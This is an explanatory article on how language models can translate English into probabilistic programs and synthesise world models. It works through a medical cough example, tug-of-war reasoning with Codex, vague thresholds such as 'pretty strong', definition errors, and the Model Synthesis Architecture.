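# Turning what language models know into probabilistic programs

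## What are word models, world models and probabilistic programs?

A probabilistic program is a computer program that makes random choices with stated probabilities and that a user can condition on observations. The user states what has happened, and the computer works out how probable everything else in the program has become. Statisticians and cognitive scientists have long written such programs by hand. More recently, researchers have had language models write them, sometimes to capture the meaning of a single sentence and sometimes to record background knowledge about a whole situation. Having a language model write a new program for the situation at hand is called model synthesis. A language model holds a great deal of knowledge about the world in a form nobody can read, but when some of that knowledge is written as a ten-line program, a person can check it and a computer can calculate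 with it. *From Word Models to World Models* (Wong, Grand and colleagues, 2023) explains the idea at length, and its title contains the two terms that most need explaining.

### Word models and world models

A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for every token that could come next, and this is the token probability. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Garg, Israel and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Programs of Thought*, treat the whole procedure as one large random process. For a prompt t (the text that the user supplies) and a continuation x₁, x₂, … xₙ, the probability of the continuation is the product of its token probabilities:

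P(x₁, …, xₙ | t) = P(x₁ | t) × P(x₂ | x₁, t) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, t)

The network stores what it learned in training in its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns the tokens so far into probabilities for the next one. A large model has billions of weights. The term "word model" refers to this implicit knowledge of the world, held in the weights as statistics of text. Wong and colleagues place language models in an older tradition of linguistics that looks for the meaning of words in the patterns of their use.

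Given the unfinished sentence "She has been coughing all week, so she probably has a", a good language model assigns a high probability to "cold" as the next word and a low one to "tuberculosis", so it has evidently learned something about coughs. But no weight is labelled "cold", and none stores the share of coughing people who have one. A user can sample continuations or ask the model for that share, but either way the result is more text. The token probability measures how likely a word is to come next, which is different from the medical probability, because people write "cold" after "cough" for many reasons besides how common colds are.

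Nothing in this procedure forces the answers to different questions to be coherent, meaning that together they follow the rules of probability. For instance, the chance of a cold and the chance of no cold should add up to one. Wong and colleagues pointed to models of 2023 that did well on some problems but failed on trivially altered versions of them. Models have improved a great deal since then. Wong and colleagues also report the opposite view, that a network which predicts human language well enough must in effect have built an internal model of what people think and talk about. Even if that is right, this internal model is in the network's weights, and no programmer has named its parts.

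A world model represents the things in a situation and how they affect one another, so that one can draw predictions from it. *Generative models*, a chapter of the web textbook *Probabilistic Models of Cognition*, describes the mind's own knowledge as a set of "working models" that capture some of the structure of the world and that one can run to see what would follow from different starting points. The chapter gives the example of a box of evenly spaced pegs with bins at the bottom. Once enough marbles have been dropped in, the heights of the piles show how strongly to expect the next marble in each bin. The box is a crude model of a leaf falling from a tree, but like a good diagram, it is useful because its parts correspond to parts of the situation and one can see which part acts on which. Wong and colleagues want their world models to be generative in this sense, describing the steps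 by which a situation comes about, including those that depend on chance.

### A cough, worked by hand

Probabilistic programs are one way to write a world model down. Garg and colleagues describe a probabilistic programming language as an ordinary one with two additions: the programmer can draw a variable at random from a stated distribution, and can condition on the value of a variable. A small medical program shows what these additions do. Wong and colleagues put it in a prompt, as a sample of the kind of text they wanted, before asking a language model to write a program about something else. In a plainer notation than the original, the part that concerns coughs is:

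```
cold         = flip(0.2)
tuberculosis = flip(0.005)
lung_cancer  = flip(0.01)

cough = (cold and flip(0.5))
     or (tuberculosis and flip(0.7))
     or (lung_cancer and flip(0.3))
     or flip(0.01)
```

Here `flip(0.2)` is a toss of a weighted coin that comes up true 20% of the time. Each run of the program produces one imaginary patient. First the coins decide which diseases the patient has, and then each disease that is present gets its own chance of causing a cough. The last line allows for a cough with no disease behind it. (The original also has stomach flu, at 0.1, which has no effect on coughs. It handles any number of named patients, and a device called `mem` keeps each patient's diseases fixed for the length of a run, so that Bob does not have a cold the first time the program looks and none the second.)

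The probability that a program assigns to something before anyone conditions it on an observation is the prior. For a cold the prior is 0.20, straight from the first line. Now a doctor hears the patient cough. Two operations bring this into the program. To condition is to state what someone has observed, in this case that `cough` is true. To query is to ask for the probability of something else, in this case `cold`. The answer, the probability after conditioning, is the posterior. By the definition of conditional probability,

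P(cold | cough) = P(cold and cough) / P(cough)

and the program contains everything needed to work out both parts. There are four routes to a cough, and a patient escapes only if all four fail. The cold route succeeds with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 and so fails with probability 0.9. The same reckoning gives 0.997 for lung cancer and 0.9965 for tuberculosis, and the route without a disease fails with probability 0.99. Hence

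P(cough) = 1 − 0.9 × 0.997 × 0.9965 × 0.99 ≈ 0.11478

This number has a name of its own, the marginal likelihood: the probability a program assigns to the observed data, averaged over its unknown quantities (which diseases the patient has). For patients who do have a cold, the cold route fails only half the time, so

P(cough | cold) = 1 − 0.5 × 0.997 × 0.9965 × 0.99 ≈ 0.50821

A fifth of patients have a cold, so patients with both a cold and a cough make up 0.2 × 0.50821 ≈ 0.10164 of the total. Dividing this by 0.11478, the fraction of all patients with a cough, gives 0.886. Learning that a patient has a cough therefore raises the probability of a cold from 0.20 to about 0.89.

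Suppose a test then shows that the patient has tuberculosis. The doctor adds this to the condition and repeats the query. The tuberculosis route now fails only three times in ten. A patient with tuberculosis and no cold coughs with probability 1 − 0.997 × 0.3 × 0.99 ≈ 0.7039, and a patient with both diseases with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.997 × 0.3 × 0.99 ≈ 0.8519. Therefore

P(cold | cough, tuberculosis) = (0.2 × 0.8519) / (0.2 × 0.8519 + 0.8 × 0.7039) ≈ 0.232

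The probability of a cold has fallen almost back to 0.20. It stays slightly higher because tuberculosis does not always produce a cough, and also having a cold makes a cough somewhat more likely. The same arithmetic gives the other entries in this table.

| What the doctor knows | Cold | Tuberculosis | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.200 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| The patient has a cough | 0.886 | 0.032 | 0.033 |
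| A cough, and tuberculosis | 0.232 | 1 | 0.011 |
| A cough, and no tuberculosis | 0.907 | 0 | 0.034 |
| Tuberculosis, no word on a cough | 0.200 | 1 | 0.010 |

The drop from 0.886 to 0.232 is an example of what the computer scientist Judea Pearl called explaining away. In the last row of the table, tuberculosis doesn't change the probability of a cold, because the program tosses a separate coin for each disease. Once the doctor has observed a cough, which either disease could have caused, learning about one disease changes the probability of the other. *Patterns of inference*, a later chapter of the same textbook, adds that evidence for one cause need not make the other less likely. It does here because either disease is enough to produce the cough. A probability can also rise with one piece of evidence and fall with the next, which the chapter contrasts with most traditional logics, where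 a new premise never removes a conclusion.

Observing a cough is also different from causing one. If someone makes the patient cough by blowing dust at them, the correct operation is to edit the program so that `cough` is true whatever the diseases, rather than to condition on it. The probability of a cold then stays at 0.20. We can distinguish the two cases because the program specifies that colds cause coughs and not the reverse, which a table of how often they occur together would not show.

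All the figures in the table follow from seven stated numbers and the structure of one definition, so they must be consistent with one another. They can still all be wrong if the seven numbers are wrong.

### Rejection sampling

Few programs are small enough to work out by hand, and the simplest general method for the rest is rejection sampling. The computer runs the program many times, discards every run in which the condition is false, and counts how often the query is true in the runs that remain. For the cough, it would discard all the patients without one and find a cold in about 89% of the others. *Conditioning*, the textbook's chapter on the subject, shows that this is equivalent to the definition of conditional probability, which is the long-run share of runs in which both the query and the condition hold, divided by the share in which the condition holds. The method can waste many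 runs. A cough turns up in one run out of 8.7, so getting a thousand usable runs takes about 8,700. A cough together with tuberculosis turns up in one run out of 273, so getting a thousand takes about 273,000. The probabilities of independent observations multiply, so if the condition is that ten unrelated patients all have a cough, only about one run in 2.5 billion is kept. *A Dynamic Programming Algorithm for Inference in Recursive Probabilistic Programs* (2012) makes the same general point, that the number of rejected samples can grow exponentially. With a measurement on a continuous scale, the method may fail completely, because the chance that a run produces exactly the observed value is zero even where the posterior is well defined.

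Wong and colleagues used rejection sampling in their demonstrations, though they call it the least efficient choice as well as the simplest and most general. Faster methods include exact enumeration, which adds up the probabilities of all possible runs, and the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which moves by small random steps among runs that already satisfy the condition. The method affects how long the answer takes and how exact it is, but the program alone determines the correct answer.

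### The probabilistic language of thought

Cognitive scientists adopted probabilistic programs as a theory of the human mind before anyone paired them with language models. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in *The Language of Thought* (1975) that people think in an internal language, whose symbols combine into complex thoughts as words combine into sentences. This would explain how a finite mind can think about endless new situations. But symbolic theories of reasoning traditionally left out uncertainty, and the probabilistic networks that could handle it worked only over a fixed set of variables.

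In *Church*, Goodman, Mansinghka and colleagues (2008) introduced a programming language named after the logician Alonzo Church. They started from an existing language in which small functions combine freely into larger ones, and added random choices and a `query` operation for drawing samples that satisfy a given condition. In *Probabilistic programs as a unifying language of thought*, Goodman, Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum state as a theorem that the mathematical system Church is based on can represent any probability distribution that a computer can compute.

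In *Concepts in a Probabilistic Language of Thought*, Goodman, Tenenbaum and Gerstenberg proposed that human concepts are functions of this kind, with chance built in. "Cough" in the program above would be an example, because it combines with other concepts and supports graded guesses. "Probabilistic language of thought" refers both to the hypothesis that people think in something like probabilistic programs and to the formal language researchers use to model this.

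There is some evidence for the hypothesis. According to *Conditioning*, a program much like the textbook's model of tug-of-war predicted very accurately how people judge the strength of ping-pong players from match results. The same chapter also describes a well-known difficulty, which is that people can badly misjudge probabilities. When told that 1% of women in a screening programme have breast cancer, that the test detects 80% of cancers, and that it gives a false alarm in 9.6% of healthy women, many people put the chance of cancer after a positive test between 70% and 90%. The correct figure is about 8%. The hypothesis leaves some room for such errors, because Goodman, Tenenbaum and Gerstenberg offer it as a description of how people represent concepts and which inferences those concepts license, and say that the process of carrying out the inferences is not directly part of it.

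Wong and colleagues kept the formal language and used a language model to translate English into it. For that use, the quality of the programs, which can be judged in more than one way, matters more than whether people really think in programs.

### Three kinds of fidelity

The medical program itself shows the difficulty, because it departs a little from its own description and adds a number that the description lacks. In the comments beside the code, Wong and colleagues write that 30% of people with lung cancer have a cough. In the program the share is about 38%, because a person with lung cancer may also cough from a cold or one of the other causes. The comments also mention a "small chance" of a cough in healthy people, which the code sets to exactly 0.01.

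A probabilistic program can be coherent and still contain inaccurate probabilities. *Generative models* assumes that 20% of patients have a cold, as Wong and colleagues do, while *Patterns of inference* uses 2% in a similar example. Both programs are coherent, but at most one can be right about any given group of patients. A language model that wrote 0.2 into a program might still answer "about one in twenty" if asked in plain English how many people have a cold.

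These failures violate different standards, and a program can meet one without meeting the others. Fidelity to the text means that the program encodes everything its source sentences state and adds nothing. Fidelity to the language model means that the program agrees with the probabilities expressed in the model's own answers and predictions. Fidelity to the world means that the program's variables, dependencies and probabilities match reality.

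## How does a language model turn sentences into a probabilistic program?

The doctor's observation of a cough entered the medical program as a condition. Goodman and Lassiter (2014), in *Probabilistic Semantics and Pragmatics*, proposed that ordinary sentences work the same way. They represented a listener's background knowledge as a program in the Church language, and each run of the program produces one way the world might be. The meaning of a sentence is an expression that is true or false in each run, and a listener who accepts the sentence keeps only the runs in which it is true. Goodman and Lassiter wrote these expressions by hand for a small fragment of English. They left open how a computer could produce one for any sentence.

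Wong and colleagues used a language model to translate sentences into programs. Their framework, rational meaning construction, has two parts. A meaning function takes a sentence and its context and returns a probability distribution over program expressions, because a sentence often has more than one reasonable translation. An inference function then runs the program and calculates the answers. In the demonstrations, the meaning function is Codex, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained further on source code, and the inference function is Church with rejection sampling.

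### Conditions, queries and definitions

The language model translates observations into conditions, questions into queries, and sentences that introduce a new word into definitions, which later sentences can use. In the demonstrations, a person labels each sentence as a condition or a query, although Wong and colleagues expect that a language model could do this too. The answer to a query depends on every condition entered so far, so statements and questions can alternate as they do in conversation.

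Codex gets the format from its prompt. The prompt contains the full code of the world model, then a handful of English sentences with translations that the researchers wrote, and finally the new sentence. After such a prompt, the most likely continuation is a line of code in the same style. Three of the handwritten examples, in plainer notation than the original, are:

```
# Condition: Alice won against Bob.
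condition( won_against([alice], [bob]) )

# Query: If Mary played against Tom, who would win?
query( won_against([mary], [tom]) )

# Condition: Bob is stronger than John.
define stronger_than(a, b) = strength(a) > strength(b)
condition( stronger_than(bob, john) )
```

Even these short translations involve some adjustment. For example, the answer to the question about Mary and Tom should be a name, but the query returns the probability that Mary wins.

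### The tug-of-war, step by step

The examples refer to a tug-of-war tournament, a standard test case in cognitive science that Goodman and Lassiter also used. The researchers wrote the world model for it themselves. In the same plain notation, it is:

```
strength(player) = normal(50, 20)     # fixed for each player
laziness(player) = uniform(0, 1)      # fixed for each player

pull(player) = strength(player) / 2   if flip(laziness(player))
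               strength(player)       otherwise

team_strength(team) = sum of pull(player) over the team
won_against(a, b)   = team_strength(a) > team_strength(b)
```

Each player has a strength drawn from a normal distribution with mean 50 and standard deviation 20, so about two thirds of players lie between 30 and 70. Laziness is the share of matches in which a player is lazy, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. In each match, the program tosses a new coin for each player, weighted by that player's laziness. A lazy player pulls with half strength, and the team that pulls harder wins.

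A friend now describes last weekend's tournament. Josh beat Lio, then Alex, and then Lio and Alex together could not beat him. Codex turns this into three conditions on `won_against`, with a "not" in the third to match the friend's wording. Wong and colleagues point out that Codex found the right function even though the sentences they gave it contain neither "won" nor "against".

Suppose one run of the program gives Josh a strength of 72, Lio 41 and Alex 55, and that Josh pulls with his full strength in all three matches. He wins the first two. In the third, if neither Lio nor Alex is lazy, their combined strength of 96 beats Josh, so the third condition is false and Church discards the run. If Alex is lazy, the pair pull with a strength of only 68.5, so Josh wins and Church keeps the run. Church repeats this until it has 1,000 simulated worlds that are consistent with everything the friend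 said.

In the worlds that remain, Josh's strength averages just under 70, a little less than one standard deviation above the mean. The estimate isn't higher, even though he beat two people at once, because laziness explains part of his record. A player about whom nothing is known is lazy in half of all matches and therefore pulls with 37.5 on average, and a pair of such players pulls with 75.

The friend's listener then asks whether Gabe, who has not played yet, would beat Josh. Before the story, Gabe's chance would have been 50%, because the program treats all players alike. Codex translates the question into a query, Church checks it in each of the 1,000 simulated worlds, and Gabe wins in 23.90% of them. The standard error is about 1.3 percentage points, so another 1,000 simulations could easily give 22% or 25%. More simulations would shrink this error, but they would not correct a poor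 translation.

Next the friend reports that Gabe did beat Josh. If Josh is often lazy, he may have thrown the match, so Gabe need not be especially strong. The win is much stronger evidence of Gabe's strength if Josh is rarely lazy. Wong and colleagues entered each possibility as a sentence, and the estimate of Gabe's strength fell when Josh was described as often lazy and rose when he was described as rarely lazy. This is explaining away, as with the cold and the tuberculosis, but here the conditions came from English sentences.

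The translation also loses the suggestion in "even working as a team" that Lio and Alex coordinated well, because the program has no variable for coordination. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that Codex encodes only what the world model can express. They list other sentences that would require a larger world model, such as that players tire during a tournament or that the winners receive $10,000. Fidelity to the text therefore depends on the world model as well as on the translator.

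### Numbers that the speaker never gave

A translation can be unfaithful by adding content as well as by losing it. In a longer dialogue about students competing against faculty, the speaker uses the phrases "pretty strong", "real slackers" and "several of the faculty". None of these contains a number, but each condition in the program needs one, so Codex translated "pretty strong" as a strength above 60, "real slackers" as a laziness above 0.9, and "several" as at least 3. Wong and colleagues regard such choices as arbitrary, with no correct answer, and judge that Codex's values suit the wording.

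The choice still affects the answers. Under the tug-of-war prior, one can work out what different thresholds for "strong" would imply about a player of whom nothing else is known:

| Condition on strength | Share of players who meet it | Their average strength | Chance of being stronger than a random player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 50 | 50% | 66 | 75% |
| Above 60 | 31% | 73 | 85% |
| Above 70 | 16% | 81 | 92% |
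| Above 75 | 11% | 85 | 95% |

A careful reader of English could defend a threshold of 60 or 70 for "pretty strong", and the two produce noticeably different predictions. Any threshold is also stricter than the phrase, since a threshold of 60 means that a player of strength 59 has no chance of being pretty strong.

In other programs the threshold hardly matters. In another demonstration, about people choosing a restaurant, each person's liking for a restaurant is close to either +10 or −10, so defining "likes" as above 0 or as above 5 selects almost exactly the same people.

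The prompt also influenced the number. One of the handwritten examples translates "Sue is very strong" as a strength above 75, and a comment in the code gives 50 as about average, so 60 is a natural value for the weaker phrase "pretty strong". The demonstration therefore shows that Codex can interpolate sensibly between values that people supplied, but not that it knows how strong a pretty strong person is.

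Lipkin, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating statistical language models as pragmatic reasoners*, tested this more strictly. They used the same tug-of-war program but no worked translations. For a sentence such as "Jack is strong", they wrote eleven conditions in code, with thresholds from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. Then they computed the probability that the Codex model code-davinci-002 assigns to each line of code as a continuation of the prompt. After rescaling, these token probabilities form a distribution over thresholds, whereas the demonstrations used a single number. In the first of two experiments, 29 people read the same sentences and marked a threshold for each with a slider.

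For sentences without a negation, such as "Jack is very strong", the model's distribution resembled people's. For sentences with a negation, such as "Jack is not weak", the resemblance was significant in only half the cases. The model did worst when the condition set an upper limit, as in "Jack is weak" or "Jack is not strong". It consistently set the threshold too high, so "weak" covered more players than people meant by it. Of these sentences, only the control, "Jack has at most average strength", produced a distribution that matched people's. These failures are notable because negation is a simple operation in logic, while "pretty" and "very" are vague.

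Two features of the method make the positive results weaker than they sound. To turn the token probability p(θ) of each condition into a distribution, Lipkin and colleagues used

P(θ) = p(θ)^α / Σ p(θ′)^α

where θ is the threshold, the sum runs over all eleven, and α controls how sharply the distribution peaks. They chose α for each sentence so that the model best fitted the human answers to the other sentences. Where the peak lies is the model's own doing, but how wide the distribution is depends partly on human data. Also, "significant" means that the two distributions were closer than they would be after shuffling the values over the thresholds. A smooth hump near the right place can pass that test without matching the human distribution closely. And since the researchers wrote the form of every condition, the experiment measured the choice of one number and not the translation of a whole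 sentence.

Linguists can also derive such a threshold from a listener's reasoning about what an informative speaker would mean by "strong" when the speaker could have said "very strong" or "weak" instead. A program can model this reasoning explicitly, but Lipkin and colleagues note that the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable as phrases grow more complex. Wong and colleagues suggest that a language model has in effect stored the results of many such calculations, because its training text contains so many sentences by people who meant something by them. That would explain why its thresholds are often reasonable. It also means that nobody can inspect the reasoning behind a particular threshold, since only the number appears in the program.

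### New words and the uncle error

Definitions let a speaker add vocabulary to a world model. Wong and colleagues demonstrate this with family trees. Their program creates a person, gives that person a partner with probability 0.5, and gives each couple up to three children. It repeats this for three generations. Handwritten functions represent relations such as `father_of`, `sister_of` and `grandfather_of`.

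This program can combine strict logic with reasoning about probabilities. In one example, a speaker says that Avery has a sister named Blake, that Charlie is their father, and that Charlie is also Dana's grandfather. Dana's parent could be Avery, Blake, or a sibling nobody has mentioned. When the speaker adds that Blake has two children, the probability that Blake is Dana's parent rises above 80%. When the speaker then says that Dana is an only child, that probability falls to zero, because a child of Blake's would have a sibling. Codex translated "only child" correctly even though the prompt didn't define it.

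Codex did worse with "uncle", another word that the program lacked. Its first attempt accepted any sibling of a parent, not only brothers, and left out uncles by marriage. The program would still run with these errors, but a query about someone's uncles would also count their aunts, and nothing in the output would reveal the mistake.

The remedy was for a person to explain the word in English on a line that begins with "Define:", for example by saying that an uncle is the brother of one's parent or the husband of one's aunt. Codex turns the definition into a new function in the world model. Wong and colleagues also tried "pibling", a gender-neutral word for an aunt or uncle, and "pāan'i", which means a father's sister in the language of the Northern Paiute, a people of the western United States. They took the second word from a table in a manuscript about a century old, and a web search for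 it found nothing. It is therefore unlikely to have been in Codex's training data, so Codex must have relied on the definition.

These cases are easier than the first attempt at "uncle". "The sister of one's father" corresponds almost word for word to the functions `sister_of` and `father_of`, so anyone can check the code against the sentence. In the first attempt, no sentence defined "uncle", so the definition had to come from what Codex had learned about families, and noticing the mistake required someone who already knew what an uncle is.

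### Writing the whole model from a description

So far the researchers had written the world model, and Codex had only added to it. In their most ambitious example, they gave Codex no tug-of-war program. The prompt contained the medical program from the previous section, with a comment that the next model was unrelated. They then described the game one sentence at a time: strength varies widely from person to person, each person is lazy a certain percentage of the time, a lazy player contributes half their strength, and the team that pulls harder wins.

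The last of these sentences, like the definition of an uncle, explains winning in terms of things already in the program. The first two introduce new random variables, which need priors. Codex gave laziness a `uniform(0, 1)` prior, the same as in the handwritten model. "A percentage of the time" implies the limits 0 and 1, but the sentence doesn't imply that every value in between is equally likely. A prior for strength is harder to choose, because "vary widely" gives neither the scale nor the shape of the distribution.

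According to Wong and colleagues, the resulting model is equivalent to the handwritten one except for superficial differences in names and parameters. Unlike the names, however, the parameters may affect the model's predictions. Their example definition of strength is a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 20, while their own tug-of-war program uses a mean of 50 and the same standard deviation. With a mean of 50, a player of exactly average strength who is lazy today pulls with 25 and beats a random opponent who pulls fully 10.6% of the time. With a mean of 100, the lazy player pulls with 50 and wins only 0.6% of the time, because halving a player's pull reduces the chance of winning far more when strengths vary less relative to the mean. The mean also affects how thresholds should be interpreted. If "pretty strong" is defined as a strength above 60, it describes 31% of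 players when the mean is 50 and 98% when it is 100.

Wong and colleagues take the meaning of "strength levels vary widely" to be a probability distribution over possible definitions, each with its own prior, rather than either of these priors. In all of the definitions, every person has a strength, and strength is a continuous quantity that differs across the population. Any single program is one draw from this distribution.

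If that is right, an answer that respects the sentence has to average over programs:

P(answer | text) = Σ P(program | text) × P(answer | program)

where the sum runs over all the programs that the text allows. If the two priors above were the only candidates and equally likely, the lazy player's chance of winning would be about 5.6%, a figure that neither program gives. The demonstrations show one translation for each sentence, so the probabilities that Church reports include uncertainty about Josh and Gabe but none about which program was the right one.

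A footnote describes a more principled alternative, which is to write a larger program that generates world models, with uncertainty about which variables exist and how each one is defined. "Players have different strength levels" would then be a condition on this larger program, just as a match result is a condition on the smaller one. Wong and colleagues find the idea appealing but think it would require new techniques. As a shortcut, they let Codex propose the definition directly. Wong's doctoral thesis, *From Words to Worlds* (2024), continues this work with models that learn new words and general theories from language. One of these models also uses feedback from the environment.

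In all of these examples, the text describes the situation fairly completely. People usually leave most of the background unsaid, and the program then has to include knowledge that the text doesn't state.

### How accurate is the translation?

Wong and colleagues do not report how often Codex translates correctly. They describe their examples as "illustrative and pedagogical" and say that they chose them for simplicity and clarity. The examples show that good translations are possible across several subjects, from family trees to colliding objects. The only mistake Wong and colleagues discuss at length is the uncle error, which they use to introduce definitions.

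Translation is difficult for people as well. For the program about colliding objects, experts wrote a short list of example translations for Codex to follow, and some contain mistakes. "A blue ball is somewhat light" is translated into code that refers to a red cube. Several other examples test whether an object is a cube, but the program creates only spheres and blocks, so no simulated scene could meet those conditions. Wong and colleagues warn that the printed code may not be the latest version and refer readers to a corrected copy online.

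Language models have become much better at writing code since Codex, which should help with mistakes like the missing "brother", which a competent reader can identify as wrong. It helps less with "pretty strong", because the text does not specify a number and even a better model would have to pick one.

An older approach makes the translation part of the probability calculation. Saparov and Mitchell (2022), in *Towards General Natural Language Understanding with Probabilistic Worldbuilding*, built a system without a neural language model, in which every step is a formula that a person can read. Their Probabilistic Worldbuilding Model describes how sentences could arise in three steps. The model first draws a theory T, which is a set of axioms about the world. From the theory it then draws a proof πᵢ for each sentence, and the conclusion xᵢ of that proof is the sentence's meaning in logical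 notation. Finally it draws the English sentence yᵢ that expresses this meaning. To read a text, an algorithm works backwards and looks for theories and proofs that make

P(T) × Π P(πᵢ | T) × P(yᵢ | xᵢ)

large, where the product runs over all the sentences. The prior P(T) favours short theories and rules out contradictory ones.

This changes how the system handles ambiguity. Given "Jason traveled to New York", the parser writes only that there is someone named Jason, and the reasoning step works out whether he is a person already in the theory. The parser also returns several likely readings of a sentence, and what the system has learned so far helps to select among them. Codex receives context too, since its prompt can contain earlier sentences, but nothing in the demonstrations checks its translations against the world model. For future work, Wong and colleagues suggest having the language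 model propose translations and a symbolic procedure score them and reject the bad ones.

Saparov and Mitchell tested their system on questions about short texts from two collections. It did better than the methods they compared it with, without training on examples from either collection. They call this a proof of concept. The results are only indirect evidence of how well the system translates sentences, because a wrong formula can still lead to the right answer, and reasoning can fail after a perfect translation. The system also treats each sentence as independent, so it cannot properly handle a pronoun that refers to an earlier sentence. Wong and colleagues chose a language model largely because it handles a far wider range of English than handmade parsers do.

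More recent research has begun to check the programs that language models write, though not always against the original text. *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a pipeline in which a language model invents scenarios, translates each one into the probabilistic programming language Pyro, and uses the calculated answers as training data. The researchers checked their programs against those that an earlier project had released for the same scenarios and questions. Agreement would be reassuring, but both programs could still omit something that the scenario states.

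*Calibration, Not Compilation* (2026) uses a standard closer to fidelity to the world. A language model drafts a program from a short description and some data. The program counts as statistically correct if its predictions are indistinguishable, under a chosen set of tests, from the process that produced the data. If the fitted program fails, the language model receives a diagnosis and tries again. The paper's example of a hidden fault is choosing the wrong distribution for counts. The two candidates, the Poisson and the negative binomial, can differ by one token in the code. Suppose a shop receives four complaints a day on average. Under a Poisson distribution, the probability of ten or more complaints in a day is 0.8%. Under a negative binomial with the same average and three times the variance, it is 7.5%. Both programs run, and both are faithful to a description that gives only the average,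 so the daily counts are needed to tell which one is wrong.

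## How can a language model's background knowledge be written out as a program?

Suppose a commentator at a tug-of-war tournament reports that Kay beat Avery in the first match but strained a shoulder muscle, which limited how hard Kay could pull from then on. Listeners will expect less of Kay in the next match. To predict the same thing, a program needs a variable for injuries, the probability of an injury, and a number for how much a shoulder injury reduces strength. The commentator gives neither number, and the tug-of-war program in the previous section has no variable for injuries.

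*Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (Wong, Collins and colleagues, 2025) introduces a Model Synthesis Architecture, working software in which a language model supplies the missing knowledge and writes the whole program. The paper also presents the architecture as a hypothesis about how people reason in unfamiliar situations.

### A small model in place of everything one knows

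An ideal reasoner would answer every question in the light of everything they know. If τ is the problem, K is all of the reasoner's background knowledge and A is the answer, the ideal is P(A | τ, K). Computing this is usually impossible, and it would also be wasteful, since very little of what a person knows has any bearing on a tug-of-war. Wong and colleagues therefore replace the ideal in two steps:

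P(A | τ, K) ≈ P(A | τ, K′) ≈ P(A | M)

Here K′ is the part of the background knowledge that seems relevant, and M is a small program that the system builds from K′ for this one problem. M is internally coherent, but it may not be coherent with the program the system builds for the next problem.

Selecting K′ is a version of what philosophers call the Frame Problem. A reasoner cannot check every known fact for relevance without doing most of the work that selection was meant to save. Wong and colleagues use a language model for this step because its training text shows which considerations people mention together. For example, someone writing about a sports injury tends to mention later matches and seldom mentions something unrelated, such as the price of rope.

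The first approximation is poor if K′ omits something that matters, such as a wet field, and the second is poor if the code does not express K′ correctly. In principle, the system chooses the candidate program that scores best on some measure of usefulness, which could weigh expected accuracy against the computation needed to produce an answer. But nobody can compute the ideal answer, so no score can measure how far a program's answer is from it. Wong and colleagues instead compared the programs' answers with people's.

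### From Kay's shoulder to a program

A problem has three parts: a description of the sport, observations about what happened, and questions. The system first translates the observations and questions into code. In a plainer notation than the original, the commentator's sentence becomes:

```
condition( pulled_muscle_in_shoulder(kay, match 1)
           and beat([kay], [avery], match 1) )
```

Neither function exists yet. In *From Word Models to World Models*, the language model usually translated sentences into the vocabulary of a finished program. Here it invents the vocabulary as it translates, and a name like `pulled_muscle_in_shoulder` is a placeholder that a later step has to define. A sentence can therefore introduce something that no programmer anticipated, but the translation can still omit some of the sentence's content. In another comment from the experiments, Kay had slept too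 little and could barely stay awake during the race. One sampled translation included both facts, and another included only the lack of sleep.

Next, the language model describes the relevant background in English. In Kay's case it wrote that pulled muscles are rare, that they affect the matches after the one in which they happen, and that an injured athlete pulls less hard. It also wrote that stronger athletes are probably more likely to put in extra effort, which the commentator had not mentioned. In the same output it lists the variables and what each one depends on. In shortened form, the list for Kay's tournament is:

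```
strength
effort_in_match          depends on: strength
pulled_muscle_in_match
pulled_muscle_earlier    depends on: pulled_muscle_in_match
athlete_pull             depends on: strength, effort_in_match,
                                     pulled_muscle_earlier
team_pull                depends on: athlete_pull
beat                     depends on: team_pull
```

Wong and colleagues added this dependency graph because they found that it made the final programs follow the English description more accurately. The system produces eight descriptions, each with its own graph, has the language model score each pair, and keeps the best.

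The language model then writes the program itself in WebPPL, a probabilistic programming language that resembles JavaScript. The lines about the injury amount to this:

```
pulled_muscle_in_match(athlete, match) = flip(0.05)

athlete_pull(athlete, match) =
    strength(athlete)
    × 0.7 if the athlete pulled a muscle in an earlier match
    × effort_in_match(athlete, match) / 100
```

This step tests only whether the program runs and returns an answer. The system does not check whether the code matches the description.

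Finally, the computer answers the questions by rejection sampling, which is slow here because injuries are rare.

For Kay, the 0.7 in the injury code matters more than the 0.05. The commentator reported Kay's injury, so every surviving run includes it, and the 0.05 affects only injuries that nobody mentioned. The 0.7 affects all of Kay's later matches. With the strength prior from the handwritten tug-of-war program (mean 50, standard deviation 20) and everyone pulling as hard as they can, an injured player of average strength beats a random opponent 23% of the time. The word "limited" is also compatible with a factor of 0.9, which would raise that figure to 40%, or 0.5, which would lower it to 11%.

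The background step can also add dependencies. For a canoe race, the language model wrote that effort is "somewhat contingent" on strength, although the description of the race doesn't mention this. In the code, the chance of a low effort is 5% for a strong athlete, 20% for an average one and 80% for a weak one. Suppose, for illustration, that a strong canoeist loses 10% of races after a normal effort and 60% after a low one. If everyone had a 20% chance of a low effort, a loss would raise the probability that this canoeist had made one from 20% to 60%. With the code's 5% chance, the same loss raises it to only 24%, which makes other explanations, such as strong opponents, more likely. The experiments didn't test whether the dependency holds for real canoeists or whether the language model would affirm it if asked.

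Some of the knowledge in these programs comes from the researchers, because the prompt at each step includes complete worked examples for other situations. For a tug-of-war program, the prompt includes handwritten examples for canoe racing, the biathlon, synchronized diving and, in the first two experiments, a student's exam. The language model's English descriptions for a biathlon and for Kay's tug-of-war contain the same sentence about how an athlete's strength ranks among other athletes, which very likely comes from the examples.

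### The Model Olympics

Wong and colleagues tested the system on short stories about made-up tournaments, which they call the Model Olympics. In one story, Peyton and Avery lose to Blake and Casey, then Peyton and Blake lose to Avery and Casey, and finally Peyton and Casey lose to Avery and Blake. Peyton is the only athlete who lost every match, so Peyton is probably weak. Each story comes with eight questions. Three are about how athletes would rank in strength among 100 random athletes, three are about an athlete's effort in a particular match, and two are about who would win a new match and by how much. The researchers recruited judges online, who answered each question with five clicks on a scale. The judges could put the clicks close together if they were sure and spread them out if they were not.

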